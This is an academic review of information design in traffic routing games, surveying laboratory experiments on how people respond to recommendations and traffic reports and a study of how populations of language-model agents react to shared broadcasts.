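Some travellers have no access to a traffic service or choose not to use it, as *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) points out. In *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, Zhu and Savla (2020) study how the share of travellers who participate affects congestion. On parallel roads, they identify a class of private recommendation schemes for which the lowest achievable average travel time never rises with participation, because the sender can always reproduce the traffic pattern that was best with fewer participants. Public messages can increase the average travel time if too many people receive them.

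The three-road example shows the difference. Drivers outside the service always take the safe road, so the average cost depends only on how many learn which road is good:

| Share of drivers using the service | Average cost if all users learn which road is good | Average cost if at most half of all drivers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
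| 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Once more than half of drivers have joined, the service has to withhold the news from some of its own users. (*Congestion Information and Efficiency* and other experiments covered in the next section inform part of a group about past traffic.)

Some traffic may belong to delivery firms, whose coordinators minimise the total travel time of their fleets. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, model a fleet that shares the roads with self-interested drivers, where each side receives its own private messages. They prove that an equilibrium exists and give conditions under which it is unique. Under those conditions, a sender can predict how both sides will respond to a scheme.

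### Do people obey?

Most laboratory tests of correlated equilibrium have used games with two players and two actions. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) reviews these tests and reports that players were more likely to follow recommendations when they clearly understood the rule behind them, knew the payoffs and trusted the other player to obey. They were also more likely to do so when obeying made everyone better off than in an ordinary equilibrium, and when they kept the same opponent from round to round.

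Their own experiment had 33 students, each playing alone against simulated traffic for 100 rounds. In each round, a student saw travel-time forecasts for three routes, a recommended route and earlier participants' rating of past recommendations. By the end, the rating was close to its maximum and students followed the recommendations very often. But they had been told to follow the recommendations in proportion to the rating, and their bonus depended on how closely their choices resembled those of earlier participants. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether drivers would follow recommendations to save themselves time.

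### Public and private persuasion

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested obedience directly, with a sender who wants people to invest whether or not it is good for them. Two players decide separately whether to invest, and the state is good or bad with equal probability. Not investing always pays 170 points. The table shows how much more or less a player gets by investing:

| | Good state, partner invests | Good state, partner doesn't | Bad state, partner invests | Bad state, partner doesn't |
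|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | +40 | +10 | −70 | −100 |
| Substitutes | +40 | +90 | −150 | −100 |

Without information, players should not invest. The sender, a computer in the first experiment, always recommends investing in the good state and sometimes does so in the bad one. Players know how likely it is to recommend investing in each state. A public recommendation goes to both players. When recommendations are private and the state is bad, the sender advises one player to invest and the other not to.

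If both players obey, each gains 40 in the good state. A recommendation to invest is worth following as long as the chance of getting it in the bad state, multiplied by the loss from following it there, is at most 40. Under complements, each player loses 70 in the bad state if both invest, and a player who invests alone loses 100. The sender can therefore mislead each player in up to 57 percent of bad states with public messages, but only 40 percent with private ones. Under substitutes, each player loses 150 in the bad state if both invest, so the limit for public messages is 27 percent, and private messages should persuade better.

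Ziegler had 432 participants play for 60 rounds, with three sets of probabilities. Participants followed 78 to 90 percent of recommendations, depending on the set, under the two sets that met the obedience condition, and 66 percent under the third, which violated it. The condition correctly predicted the direction of the difference, though many participants trusted a sender they should have doubted.

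Under complements, public messages raised investment by about 9 percentage points compared with private ones, while theory predicted an increase of 3. Under substitutes, theory predicted that public messages would lower investment by about 4 points, but public and private messages did equally well. Participants followed public recommendations more often, by about 5 points when the obedience condition held, which cancelled the advantage private messages should have had.

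Ziegler suggests two explanations. The first is that private messages are harder to think through, because a player has to consider what the partner might have heard. Participants made more mistakes in quizzes about private messages, and their behaviour varied more within groups. In the groups with less variation, private messages persuaded better than public ones under substitutes, by about 5 points. But doubts about the partner are a more natural reason to ignore advice under complements, because under substitutes a partner who fails to invest in the good state makes investing more profitable.

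The second explanation is that people dislike being singled out. In the first round with a new set of probabilities, some participants received a recommendation to invest even though the state was bad. They followed later recommendations about 13 percentage points less often than others did if the message was private, but almost as often if it was public and their partner had received the same bad advice. Ziegler attributes about 61 percent of the unexpected advantage of public messages to complexity and the rest to bad advice, but had not planned these analyses. A separate test with lotteries ruled out differences in risk as an explanation.

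In a second experiment with 360 participants, people acted as senders and earned more when others invested. They chose public messages in 55 percent of rounds, and more often under complements than under substitutes.

### Recommendations or a tax

Ziegler's senders tried to exploit their audience. Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, instead tested recommendations meant to help a group avoid congestion, and compared them with a tax. In each round, five players chose between two boxes. Box A paid 30 points in the good state and 10 in the bad state, and the two states were equally likely. Box B paid 30 − 5X points, where X was the number of players who chose it. The group's total payoff is highest when nobody chooses box B in the good state and two players choose it in the bad state.

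The 170 participants first played 10 rounds without any intervention. If players don't know the state, two of the five should enter in equilibrium, because both boxes then pay 20 on average. (Lu's paper contradicts itself on whether players could see the state, but it describes the state as hidden until after they chose, and an average of about 1.87 players entered in both states.) Half of the participants then played 10 rounds with private recommendations. In the good state, all five players were advised to choose A. In the bad state, two players picked at random were advised to choose B and the other three to choose A. The other half of the participants instead paid a tax of 5 points for choosing B.

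| Average number entering box B | Best for the group | Before recommendations | With recommendations | Before tax | With tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0 | 1.90 | 1.28 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| Bad state | 2 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 2.00 | 1.38 |

Participants followed about 75 percent of recommendations, but in the bad state more of them chose B than was optimal. The two advised to choose B did so 81 percent of the time, for an average of about 1.62 people choosing B. The three advised to choose A chose B anyway 29 percent of the time, which added another 0.87 and brought the average to about 2.49.

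Lu attributes the overshooting to strategic gambling. A player advised to choose A knows that the state might still be bad, and may enter box B hoping that others will obey and leave it uncrowded. On average, this gamble was worth less than obeying. After advice to choose A, the state is good with probability 62.5 percent, so box A is worth 22.5 points on average. Entering B would be worth 21.25 points if everyone else obeyed, but was worth only about 17.7 given how often the others actually entered.

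Simple mistakes would also have raised entry. In the bad state, two players were advised to enter and three to stay out, so if all five disobeyed with the same probability e, the expected number entering would be 2(1 − e) + 3e, or 2 + e. With a quarter disobeying, the expected number would be 2.25, and the extra 0.25 is about half of the overshoot. Players also had little basis for judging the advice. Lu told them that the good state was "more likely" after a recommendation to choose A, but not how much more likely, and they met a new group every round. Entry in the bad state rose by about 0.1 per round, which Lu takes as a sign that gambling spread with experience, though only three sessions used recommendations.

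Lu concludes that the tax worked better than the recommendations. The paper reports that the group's average payoff rose from 93.0 to 95.7 points with the tax and fell from 92.8 to 87.3 with recommendations. These averages do not match the payoffs and entry numbers in the same paper. If the two states count equally, those payoffs and entry numbers imply that recommendations raised the average from about 95 to 101, out of a possible 110. The tax raised it from about 96 to 101 if the group gets the tax revenue back, and lowered it to 94 if not.

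The tax had a steadier effect, with no clear trend over its 10 rounds, and players could understand it without forming beliefs about other people's messages. But a fixed tax cannot vary with the state. It reduced entry by 0.53 in the good state, where any entry was wasteful, and by 0.62 in the bad state, where entry had already been optimal. Entry in the bad state therefore ended up further from the optimum than it did under the recommendations.

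## Laboratory experiments on congestion with human players

Most congestion experiments give players information about traffic but no advice. Some reports describe past traffic, which tells players only how others have behaved. Others describe current conditions, which affect payoffs regardless of what people did before. In nearly all these experiments, the average number of people on each road comes close to equilibrium, but individuals keep switching roads.

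### Two hundred rounds on two roads

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 students in Bonn choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The trip took 6 + 2m with m players on the main road, and 12 + 3s with s players on the side road. Each player earned 40 minus the travel time. In equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and 6 the side road, every trip takes 30 and everyone earns 10. The group then earns 180 in total, just below the maximum of 181, which it would reach if one more player took the side road.

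After each round, players in six sessions learned only the travel time on the road they had chosen. In six other sessions, players also learned the travel time on the other road. The experiment did not compare public with private messages.

| | Average number on the side road | Standard deviation | Players changing roads per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with fixed choices | 6 | 0 | 0 |
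| Equilibrium if everyone chooses at random | 5.72 | 1.98 | 7.8 |
| Measured, own road's time only | 5.98 | 1.78 | 4.8 |
| Measured, both roads' times | 6.06 | 1.67 | 4.3 |

The average number of players on each road was within 0.17 of the equilibrium in every session, but traffic was still fluctuating in the last rounds, with about a quarter of the players changing roads each round. Showing players the travel times on both roads reduced the fluctuations by a small but statistically significant amount. Selten and colleagues suggest that players who saw only their own road's travel time sometimes took the other road to check its travel time.

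The fluctuations added little to the average travel time. Putting the measured averages and standard deviations into the travel-time formulas gives an average trip of about 30.9 with own-road feedback and 30.8 with feedback on both roads, compared with 30 in equilibrium. In every session, players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. This doesn't prove that switching lowered their earnings, because people may also switch more when they are doing badly.

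### Direct and contrary responders

After a slow trip, a player might switch roads to avoid the crowd. Selten and colleagues call this a *direct* response. In a *contrary* response, a player stays on the slow road because they expect others to leave it, or leaves a fast road because they expect its good result to attract others.

To classify the players, they counted how often each one changed roads or stayed after earning less than the equilibrium payoff of 10, and after earning more. If c₋ and s₋ are the numbers of changes and stays after bad rounds, and c₊ and s₊ the numbers after good ones, the score is

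Q = (c₋s₊ − c₊s₋) / (c₋s₊ + c₊s₋)

Scores range from −1 to 1, with mostly contrary responders at the low end and mostly direct responders at the high end. A player who changed roads after half of 100 bad rounds and a fifth of 100 good ones would score 0.6. About 44 percent of players scored above 0.5, 14 percent scored below −0.5, and the other 42 percent fell in between.

The two kinds of player partly cancel each other out, because after a crowded day on the main road, direct responders leave it while contrary responders on the side road move onto it. They resemble the followers and avoiders that level-of-reasoning models predict on two roads. When most people respond directly, a contrary response should work better, because it leads away from the road the others are moving to. In *Contrarians do better*, Meneguzzer (2019) found that contrary responders performed better in a simulated day-to-day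 route-choice experiment.

### Informing nobody, half the group or everyone

Charles Noussair and Liang Qiao varied how many people saw past traffic. Their main finding in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* is that informing everyone hurts early on but helps later. The design and most of the numbers below come from their *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025).

Each of 48 groups had six players, who chose between roads a and b. The cost to each player, in points, was the number of players on a for those who took a, and twice the number on b for those who took b. With four players on a and two on b, everyone's cost is 4. This split is the pure-strategy equilibrium and gives the lowest possible average cost. If n players take a, the average cost is 4 + (n − 4)²/2, so one player on the wrong road raises the average by half a point. If all six players randomized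 with the same equilibrium probabilities, the expected cost would be 4.67.

Players also received a random reward of 6 to 16 points for arriving. Uninformed players saw only the reward minus the cost, so they could not tell exactly how crowded their road had been. Informed players saw how many players had used each road in every past round. Each group played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with three players informed and 40 with all six informed, in an order that varied between groups. Everyone knew how many players were informed. Informing more players spread the information more widely within the group, but it also increased how much the group knew about traffic in total.

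The average costs below come from the first two conditions that each group played:

| Players informed | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 31–40 | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Six | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everyone was significantly worse than informing nobody in the first ten rounds and significantly better in the last ten. The averages over all 40 rounds did not differ significantly. Informing half the group avoided the early harm, but its results did not differ significantly from either of the others.

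The improvement came partly from groups learning to keep a good split. In the first condition each group played, fully informed groups that had reached the 4:2 split kept it in the next round 23 percent of the time during the first ten rounds and 69 percent of the time during the last ten. Uninformed groups kept it about a third of the time in both periods, because none of their members could see that the roads were balanced. The difference in the last ten rounds is smaller when all three conditions are included, at 65 percent with everyone informed and 46 percent with nobody informed.

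In the last ten rounds, the benefit of informing everyone was clearest in the 36 groups that played in China, where the average cost was 4.30 with everyone informed and 4.49 with nobody informed. In the 12 American groups, the corresponding figures were 4.48 and 4.52, and costs were lowest, at 4.38, with half the players informed. Experience with information also seems to have helped players after they stopped receiving it. Groups that played the uninformed condition last had an average cost of 4.38 over its 40 rounds, compared with 4.59 for those that played it first.

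When half the group was informed, the informed players had an advantage over the others. In the first condition played, their average cost was 4.49, compared with 4.63 for uninformed players. The two types of player used road a about equally often, so the informed players must have been better at choosing when to take each road. When Noussair and Qiao later let players decide whether to be informed, at a price or for a bonus, 17 of the 48 groups ended up with nobody informed and 12 with everyone informed. Average costs in these two kinds of group did not differ significantly.

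### Public records of a bad equilibrium

Learning faster can also hurt a group if the equilibrium is bad. Gisches and Rapoport (2012) tested this in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* with a version of the Braess paradox, in which extra roads make every trip slower in equilibrium.

Ten groups of 18 students in Arizona first played 60 rounds on a network with two free shortcuts, then 60 rounds on the same network without them. Without the shortcuts there are four routes, each with one stretch that always costs 130 and one whose cost rises with traffic. In equilibrium, three players take each of two routes and six take each of the other two, and every trip costs 190. Each shortcut lets players skip the fixed-cost stretches and use two congested ones instead. In equilibrium all 18 players do so, six on one new route and twelve on the other, and every trip costs 240. Players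 earned 290 minus the cost of their trip.

After each round, players in five groups saw how many people had taken each route and what they had earned. In the other five, players saw only their own payoff and the number of people on their own route. Gisches and Rapoport call these conditions public and private monitoring. Both conditions inform players about past traffic, but public monitoring gives them more information and gives everyone the same information.

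| Network | Equilibrium payoff | Average payoff, public | Average payoff, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shortcuts | 50 | 56.6 | 62.9 |
| Without shortcuts | 100 | 91.0 | 93.5 |

With the shortcuts available, groups under public and private monitoring both moved slowly towards the bad equilibrium. In the last ten rounds, an average of 15.8 of the 18 players took the shortcuts under public monitoring and 14.9 under private monitoring. Groups under public monitoring earned less, partly because they learned to use the shortcuts sooner.

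That cannot explain the difference in earnings in the game without the shortcuts, where the equilibrium is the best outcome for the group. Average traffic on each of the four routes was almost the same under both kinds of monitoring, and close to equilibrium. Because costs rise with traffic, lower earnings at the same average traffic mean that traffic fluctuated more from round to round. In the Bonn experiment, by contrast, more feedback made traffic steadier. But the difference here was small, there were only five groups in each condition, and the tests of overall payoffs treated players as independent even though members of the same group affected each other's earnings. The result is therefore weak evidence that public records make traffic less stable.

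### Choosing when to leave

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2008), in *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information*, found no effect of public information. Their players chose when to leave rather than which road to take. The game was a version of the bottleneck model from economics, in which drivers who set out at the same time form a queue, and those who avoid the queue may arrive too early or too late.

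The experiments varied the cost of delay and the amount of public information about how many people had left at each time in the past. Congestion occurred in every condition, and travel costs were close to the equilibrium prediction. A 2006 working paper with the same title, by Boun My, Denant-Boèmont and colleagues, reports that quadrupling the number of drivers made no difference either.

This result may not conflict with the effect of information in Noussair and Qiao's experiment. Their three conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all 40 rounds, because informing everyone did harm early and helped later, and these effects largely cancelled out. A comparison of total costs could miss a similar reversal in the departure-time game. A record of past departures may also be harder to use than a count of cars on two roads, because players must choose among many departure times.

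### News about today's roads

Reports on road conditions raise a different problem, because drivers can respond to them correctly and still make the average trip slower. Lindsey and colleagues developed a theory that predicts when this happens and tested it in a companion experiment, published in 2014 with Amnon Rapoport as first author. Players chose between two congested roads, with and without advance information about that day's conditions on both.

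The results supported the theory's predictions that such information raises average costs when both roads are good or bad together and lowers them when conditions vary independently. Players who changed roads more often again earned less, as Lindsey and colleagues also report. The experiment compared telling everyone with telling no one, so it shows the effect of shared information but not how much of that effect comes from the sharing.

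In *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (2017), Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues instead gave players information during their trips. Twelve groups of 12 played 20 rounds with this information and 20 without it. Six groups started with the information and six without it. The upper route had a stretch with a fixed cost of 10, followed by one whose cost equalled the number of players on it. The lower route had the same two kinds of stretch in reverse order. A shortcut joined the two congested stretches. It normally cost 1, but in 20 percent of rounds an incident raised the cost to 20.

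Without information, players had to choose their whole route at the start. In equilibrium they avoid the shortcut, because its expected cost of 4.8 is too high, and the 12 trips cost 192 in total. With information, players on the lower route learned at the junction whether there was an incident. Some then take the shortcut whenever it is clear, which crowds both congested stretches and raises the expected total cost to 216.

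| | Upper route | Shortcut | Lower route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, predicted | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| No information, measured | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Informed, no incident, predicted | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Informed, no incident, measured | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Informed, incident, predicted | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Informed, incident, measured | 4.3 | 0.1 | 7.6 |

The informed players behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Total costs averaged 219.2 with information and 210.6 without it, and were higher with information in 11 of the 12 groups. The increase of 8.5 was much smaller than the predicted 24, mainly because uninformed players risked taking the shortcut. They did so less with experience, and in the last three rounds costs were 194.8 without information and 219.3 with it.

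Information still made trips more predictable. The standard deviation of total costs was 15.5 with information and 24.9 without. In rounds with an incident, costs were also generally lower with information. The loss came from the more common rounds in which the shortcut was clear and too many people used it.

Wijayaratna and colleagues describe experiments by Xuan Lu, Song Gao and others on different networks, where one of three routes might have an incident. Information received during the trip reduced total travel time, but the reduction was smaller when players also learned afterwards how the routes they had not taken had performed.

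Experiments can also give players information about current traffic instead of incidents. In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) had ten groups of 18 play 50 rounds on a network with eight overlapping routes. In five groups, players chose their whole route at the start of each round. In the other five, they chose one segment at a time and saw at each junction how many players had gone each way. All players saw full traffic counts after every round.

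Both versions have the same equilibrium traffic, in which players use six of the routes and every trip costs 100. More than 3.3 billion different assignments of the 18 players to routes produce this traffic. Average traffic still approached the equilibrium quickly in both versions, with no significant difference between them. Players who had to commit to a route at the start changed routes more often from round to round, but these extra changes cancelled out.

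None of these experiments tested the effect of publicity alone. That would require giving people the same message and changing only whether they know that others have it. Ziegler's investment experiment came closer by comparing public with private recommendations. Lu's later experiment with two boxes used private recommendations but had no public version for comparison.

### Why traffic nearly balances

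Learning from payoffs can explain the near-balance even if no player predicts what others will do. If too many people take a road, it pays less than usual, and those who took it become a little less likely to choose it again. This keeps average traffic close to equilibrium, while chance in individual choices keeps traffic fluctuating.

Selten and colleagues simulated this kind of learning with 18 players and four strategies: taking the main road, taking the side road, responding directly and responding contrarily. Players chose each strategy with a probability proportional to a starting weight plus the payoffs it had earned so far. Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 combinations of starting weights and found one for which all six measures they compared fell within the range of the 12 sessions. With those weights, an average of 5.88 players took the side road, with a standard deviation of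 1.65, and there were 5.17 road changes per round. A match is less impressive after searching so many combinations, but the result shows that simple learning can produce the pattern.

Similar models describe behaviour in other experiments. Boun My and colleagues found that a learning model with no adjustable parameters described individual departure times best. Lu, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to predict daily traffic over 120 rounds on a network with random incidents. In Mak and colleagues' model, players try to minimise regret but also tend to repeat their last choice, more strongly when they receive information on the way.

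In models that use only a player's own payoffs, information about the other road has no effect. These models fit the departure-time experiment, where public information made no difference, but not the late improvement in Noussair and Qiao's fully informed groups. Gisches and Rapoport address this by letting players under public monitoring also learn from routes they did not take, at half the weight of their own experience. Their model reproduces the average traffic in both conditions, but its traffic fluctuates much less than in the real data.

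Another possibility is that people learn from only a few past rounds. Suppose a player recalls two rounds at random and picks the road that did better in them. If the two roads do equally well on average, some pairs of rounds will favour one road and some the other, so she keeps switching however much experience she has.

Noussair and Qiao compared small-sample models, in which players draw on a few past rounds, with EWA-lite, in which players build up a record of the payoff each road gave or would have given. For the first condition each group played, the best small-sample model had an error score of 1.8, against 9.8 for EWA-lite. The small-sample model fitted best when players drew only one or two past rounds. In a 2025 working paper, they add that groups over-react and under-react to cost differences about equally often whatever the level of information, which is also consistent with players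 relying on small samples.

Players' reliance on small samples of past rounds does not explain the main result. In simulations where all players sample the same number of past rounds, information makes traffic in late rounds more efficient only if that number is at least 13, and informing everyone is never the best policy. For some values of its parameter, EWA-lite predicts that informing everyone is best in late rounds, but it fits the data worse overall. In the experiment, uninformed players in half-informed groups also paid more than informed ones, whereas both models predict that they would pay less.

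Stable differences between people would make traffic steadier than if everyone chose at random. Suppose that in the Bonn experiment eight players always took the main road, two always took the side road and the other eight flipped coins. On average, six would take the side road, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If all 18 chose at random in equilibrium, the standard deviation would be 1.98. The measured standard deviations lie between these two. In one of Gisches and Rapoport's groups, one player chose the same route in all 60 rounds on each network, while four others switched almost every round.

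However, such differences may have developed during the experiment. Selten and colleagues' simulated players all began with identical weights, but many came to rely mainly on one strategy because, by chance, different choices earned them more early on. Only 4 of the 216 human players never changed roads, so a permanent division into main-road and side-road drivers cannot explain most of the near-balance.

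The last explanation is that people anticipate each other. Contrary responders act as if they expect others to respond directly, which seems to be the best evidence for this explanation, but they could behave this way without thinking about other drivers. Someone relying on small samples can leave a road after a good day because she recalls two bad ones, and in the Bonn simulation contrary behaviour spread whenever it brought higher payoffs.

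Gisches and Rapoport's results suggest that people do not need detailed knowledge of others' choices to reach equilibrium. But they go too far in arguing that anticipation was impossible under private monitoring and that learning probably explains behaviour in both of their conditions. A player who finds her route crowded can still guess that others will leave it, even if she can't see the other routes, so the results do not show that people ignore what others might do.

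### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of anticipation would be to ask players, before each choice, how many people they expect on each road. Contrary responders who anticipate others should predict that a road that was crowded in the last round will be emptier in the next. If they expect it to stay crowded, or have no consistent expectation, learning is a better explanation.

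Another test would give all players the same payoffs and traffic records but tell some of them that computers had chosen in advance what all the other cars would do. Players who learn from payoffs or recall a few past rounds should behave as before, while those who had been anticipating human reactions should change their choices as soon as they are told.

Bringing players back in new groups would show whether their differences are stable. If direct and contrary responses are lasting habits, the same people should show them again from the first rounds, whereas if the differences come from early luck, a player's old score should be a poor predictor of her responses in a new group. Placing several known contrary responders in one group would also show whether they keep responding that way when doing so no longer raises their payoffs.

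Long sessions could help distinguish whether players rely on accumulated payoffs or on small samples of past rounds. If they rely on accumulated payoffs, each new round should matter less over time and switching should usually decline, whereas a player who always samples two past rounds should keep switching. The evidence from Bonn is mixed. Switching declined in all six sessions where players saw both roads' times, but in the six where they saw only their own road's time, it rose in two, fell in two and showed no clear trend in two.

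To isolate publicity, an experimenter could give every player the same tip in the first round and tell only some groups that everyone has it. No one would yet have any payoffs to learn from, so if the groups chose differently, the difference would have to come from what players expected others to do. (The next section includes a 2026 experiment in which groups of people received a shared tip and a warning.)

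## Populations of AI agents that read the same broadcast

People on a two-road network stay close to balance partly because they don't all react alike. Copies of a single AI model are much more alike, and Ezaki and colleagues tested how a population of them responds to the same traffic report.

Fifty agents played the two-road game for 60 days. Each choice came from a separate request to GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The prompt described how travel time depends on traffic and listed the agent's road and travel time on each of the previous five days. The agent was also told that all the drivers had similar information and was asked to consider how the others might react to it. The model returned a road and a one-sentence reason.

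### Four broadcasts

Each prompt also contained one of four broadcasts:

- no report;
- yesterday's travel times on both roads;
- a tip, such as "Route B is currently less crowded";
- the same tip with a warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch to B, which might then become congested.

The researchers ran each version ten times. The table shows the results for days 6 to 60, with medians across runs in the first two columns and means in the third.

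| Broadcast | Average trip (minutes) | Agents changing roads each day | Agents on the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |

All four populations did worse than if they had flipped coins, which would have given an average of 60.8 minutes.

Without a report, the agents tended to switch roads together. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road. The next day all 29 left it, while 19 of the 21 on the other road stayed, which put 2 agents on the first road and 48 on the second. From then on nearly everyone changed roads every day. The agents' own trips gave them much the same information as a broadcast would have. The two roads' travel times always add up to 120 minutes, so an agent that had spent 95 minutes on one road could work out that the other had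 taken about 25.

The agents could therefore have inferred all the information about yesterday's traffic in the broadcasts. The broadcasts still changed the average trip by up to half an hour, so their effect must have come from how the agents responded to the wording.

Adding the warning to the tip lengthened the average trip by 27 to 32 minutes in all ten pairs of runs. With the warning, about 96 percent of agents used the same road and stayed on it. This is not an equilibrium, because at a 47:3 split, an agent on the crowded road would cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 if it switched while the others stayed.

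The warning that agents would switch to the road named in the tip kept them off it, so that road was still the emptier one the next morning and the next broadcast named it again. In similar runs with 20 agents, the few that took the empty road went back to the crowded one the next day, even though their trip had been fast. When the researchers extended the ten 50-agent runs to day 100, all ten populations remained in this pattern. The agents behaved like second-level drivers, who avoid the road they expect others to choose.

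The pattern lasted only as long as the message. In other runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times on day 31. Almost all the agents moved to the empty road at once, which moved the jam there, but by days 36 to 50 the average trip had fallen to between 67 and 74 minutes. When the researchers instead replaced travel times with the tip and warning, no agent took the named road the next day.

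For comparison, the researchers simulated drivers with a simple learning rule that tends to favour whichever road has recently been faster. These drivers averaged 61 minutes without a report and 91 minutes when a report gave them travel times, because the report made them swing between the roads. The same information had steadied the language-model agents.

### A steady lean or daily variation

A population can waste time by leaning the same way every day or by varying from day to day. Let f be the share of agents on the road that was less crowded the day before. The cost of an uneven split depends only on its distance from one half, so the average trip over many days takes

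60 + 160(f̄ − 1/2)² + 160 Var(f)

minutes, where f̄ is the average of f and Var(f) is its variance. (Days that follow an exact tie don't count, because neither road was emptier.) The second term is the cost of a steady lean, and the third is the cost of daily variation. Averaging the ten runs of each version gives:

| Broadcast | Minutes lost to a steady lean | Minutes lost to variation |
|---|---|---|
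| None | 34.1 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Tip | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Tip and warning | 34.1 | 0.2 |

Without a report, nearly all the agents took the road that had been emptier the day before. With the warning, nearly all avoided it, and they lost the same amount of time by crowding the other road. With the bare tip, the agents split almost evenly between the roads on average, but they lost 4.2 minutes to variation in the split, compared with 0.8 for independent coin flips, so their choices were still correlated.

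### Warning some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues also gave the tip and warning to some agents while the rest received yesterday's travel times. In populations of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In populations of 50, the average trip was shortest, at 63.5 minutes, with 12 agents warned.

The two groups have opposite leans. Among agents that receive travel times, about 69.5 percent take the road that was emptier the day before, and among warned agents only 3.8 percent do. If a share x receives the warning and both groups keep their habits, traffic is balanced on average when

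0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 1/2

which gives x = 0.30. A minority is enough because warned agents avoid the emptier road much more strongly than the others favour it.

This calculation predicts an average trip of 60.2 minutes when 12 of 50 agents are warned. That is about three minutes less than the researchers measured, because the calculation ignores daily variation. When everyone received the bare tip, trips averaged 64 minutes, nearly as short as with the best mixture, so the experiment provides little reason to send the warning to anyone.

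### Other models and more reasoning

The researchers repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with other models and with settings that let a model reason in text before answering. Each row gives averages over five pairs of runs.

| Model | Trip with tip (minutes) | Trip with tip and warning | On named road with tip | On named road with tip and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 56% | 4% |
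| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 58% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 85.3 | 88.0 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 78.1 | 83.3 | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5% | 7% |

The warning made agents avoid the named road more in every setting except the last, where they already avoided it almost completely. Overall, it added only a few minutes for Claude and Gemini. Avoiding the road more added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but their choices also varied less from day to day, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes.

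When drivers choose between two roads, thinking a step further ahead does not always reduce crowding. Reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much less likely to crowd one road after a warning. It had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna, which at its default setting crowded one road in all ten runs, with or without the warning. When given the tip without the warning, Luna mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in its stated reasons for 88 percent of decisions, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, though stated reasons may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

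The warning's wording also affected travel times. One paraphrase produced the same crowding as the original, but another shortened the average trip to 83 minutes. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning shortened the average trip from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them to the bare tip lengthened it from 64 minutes to 80.

### Groups of people

In the human part of the study, 240 people played in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip and warning. The average trip took 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about the same as coin flipping. GPT-5.4-mini populations of the same size averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

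On average, people took the previously emptier road 51 percent of the time, whether they saw the warning or the travel times, but individuals differed widely. Of the 120 people who saw the warning, 11 took the road it named less than a tenth of the time and 9 took it at least nine-tenths of the time. Each person's tendency was stable, with a correlation between the first and second halves of the game of 0.81 for the warning and 0.73 for travel times. Of the 100 agents that received the warning, 98 took the named road less than a tenth of the time.

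Followers and avoiders kept the average near one half, but their stable habits did little else for the group. Twenty identical people flipping coins would have averaged 62.0 minutes per trip. People choosing independently, with fixed tendencies that differed as much as this group's, would have averaged about 61.5 minutes.

The human groups stayed near balance under two quite different messages, but none received the bare tip, so the experiment does not isolate the warning's effect on them.

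### People and agents on the same roads

Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4-mini agents in 24 groups of 20, and every group received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The first row of the table repeats the result for the all-human groups.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip | Whole group | People on the named road |
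|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

When all 15 agents crowd onto one road, the group does best if the five people take the other. The crowded road then takes 80 minutes and the other 40, which is close to the measured averages. If the people had split as evenly as they did in all-human groups, the group average would have been about 80 minutes instead of 71. Most of the improvement went to the people. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people but none of the agents averaged less than 60 minutes.

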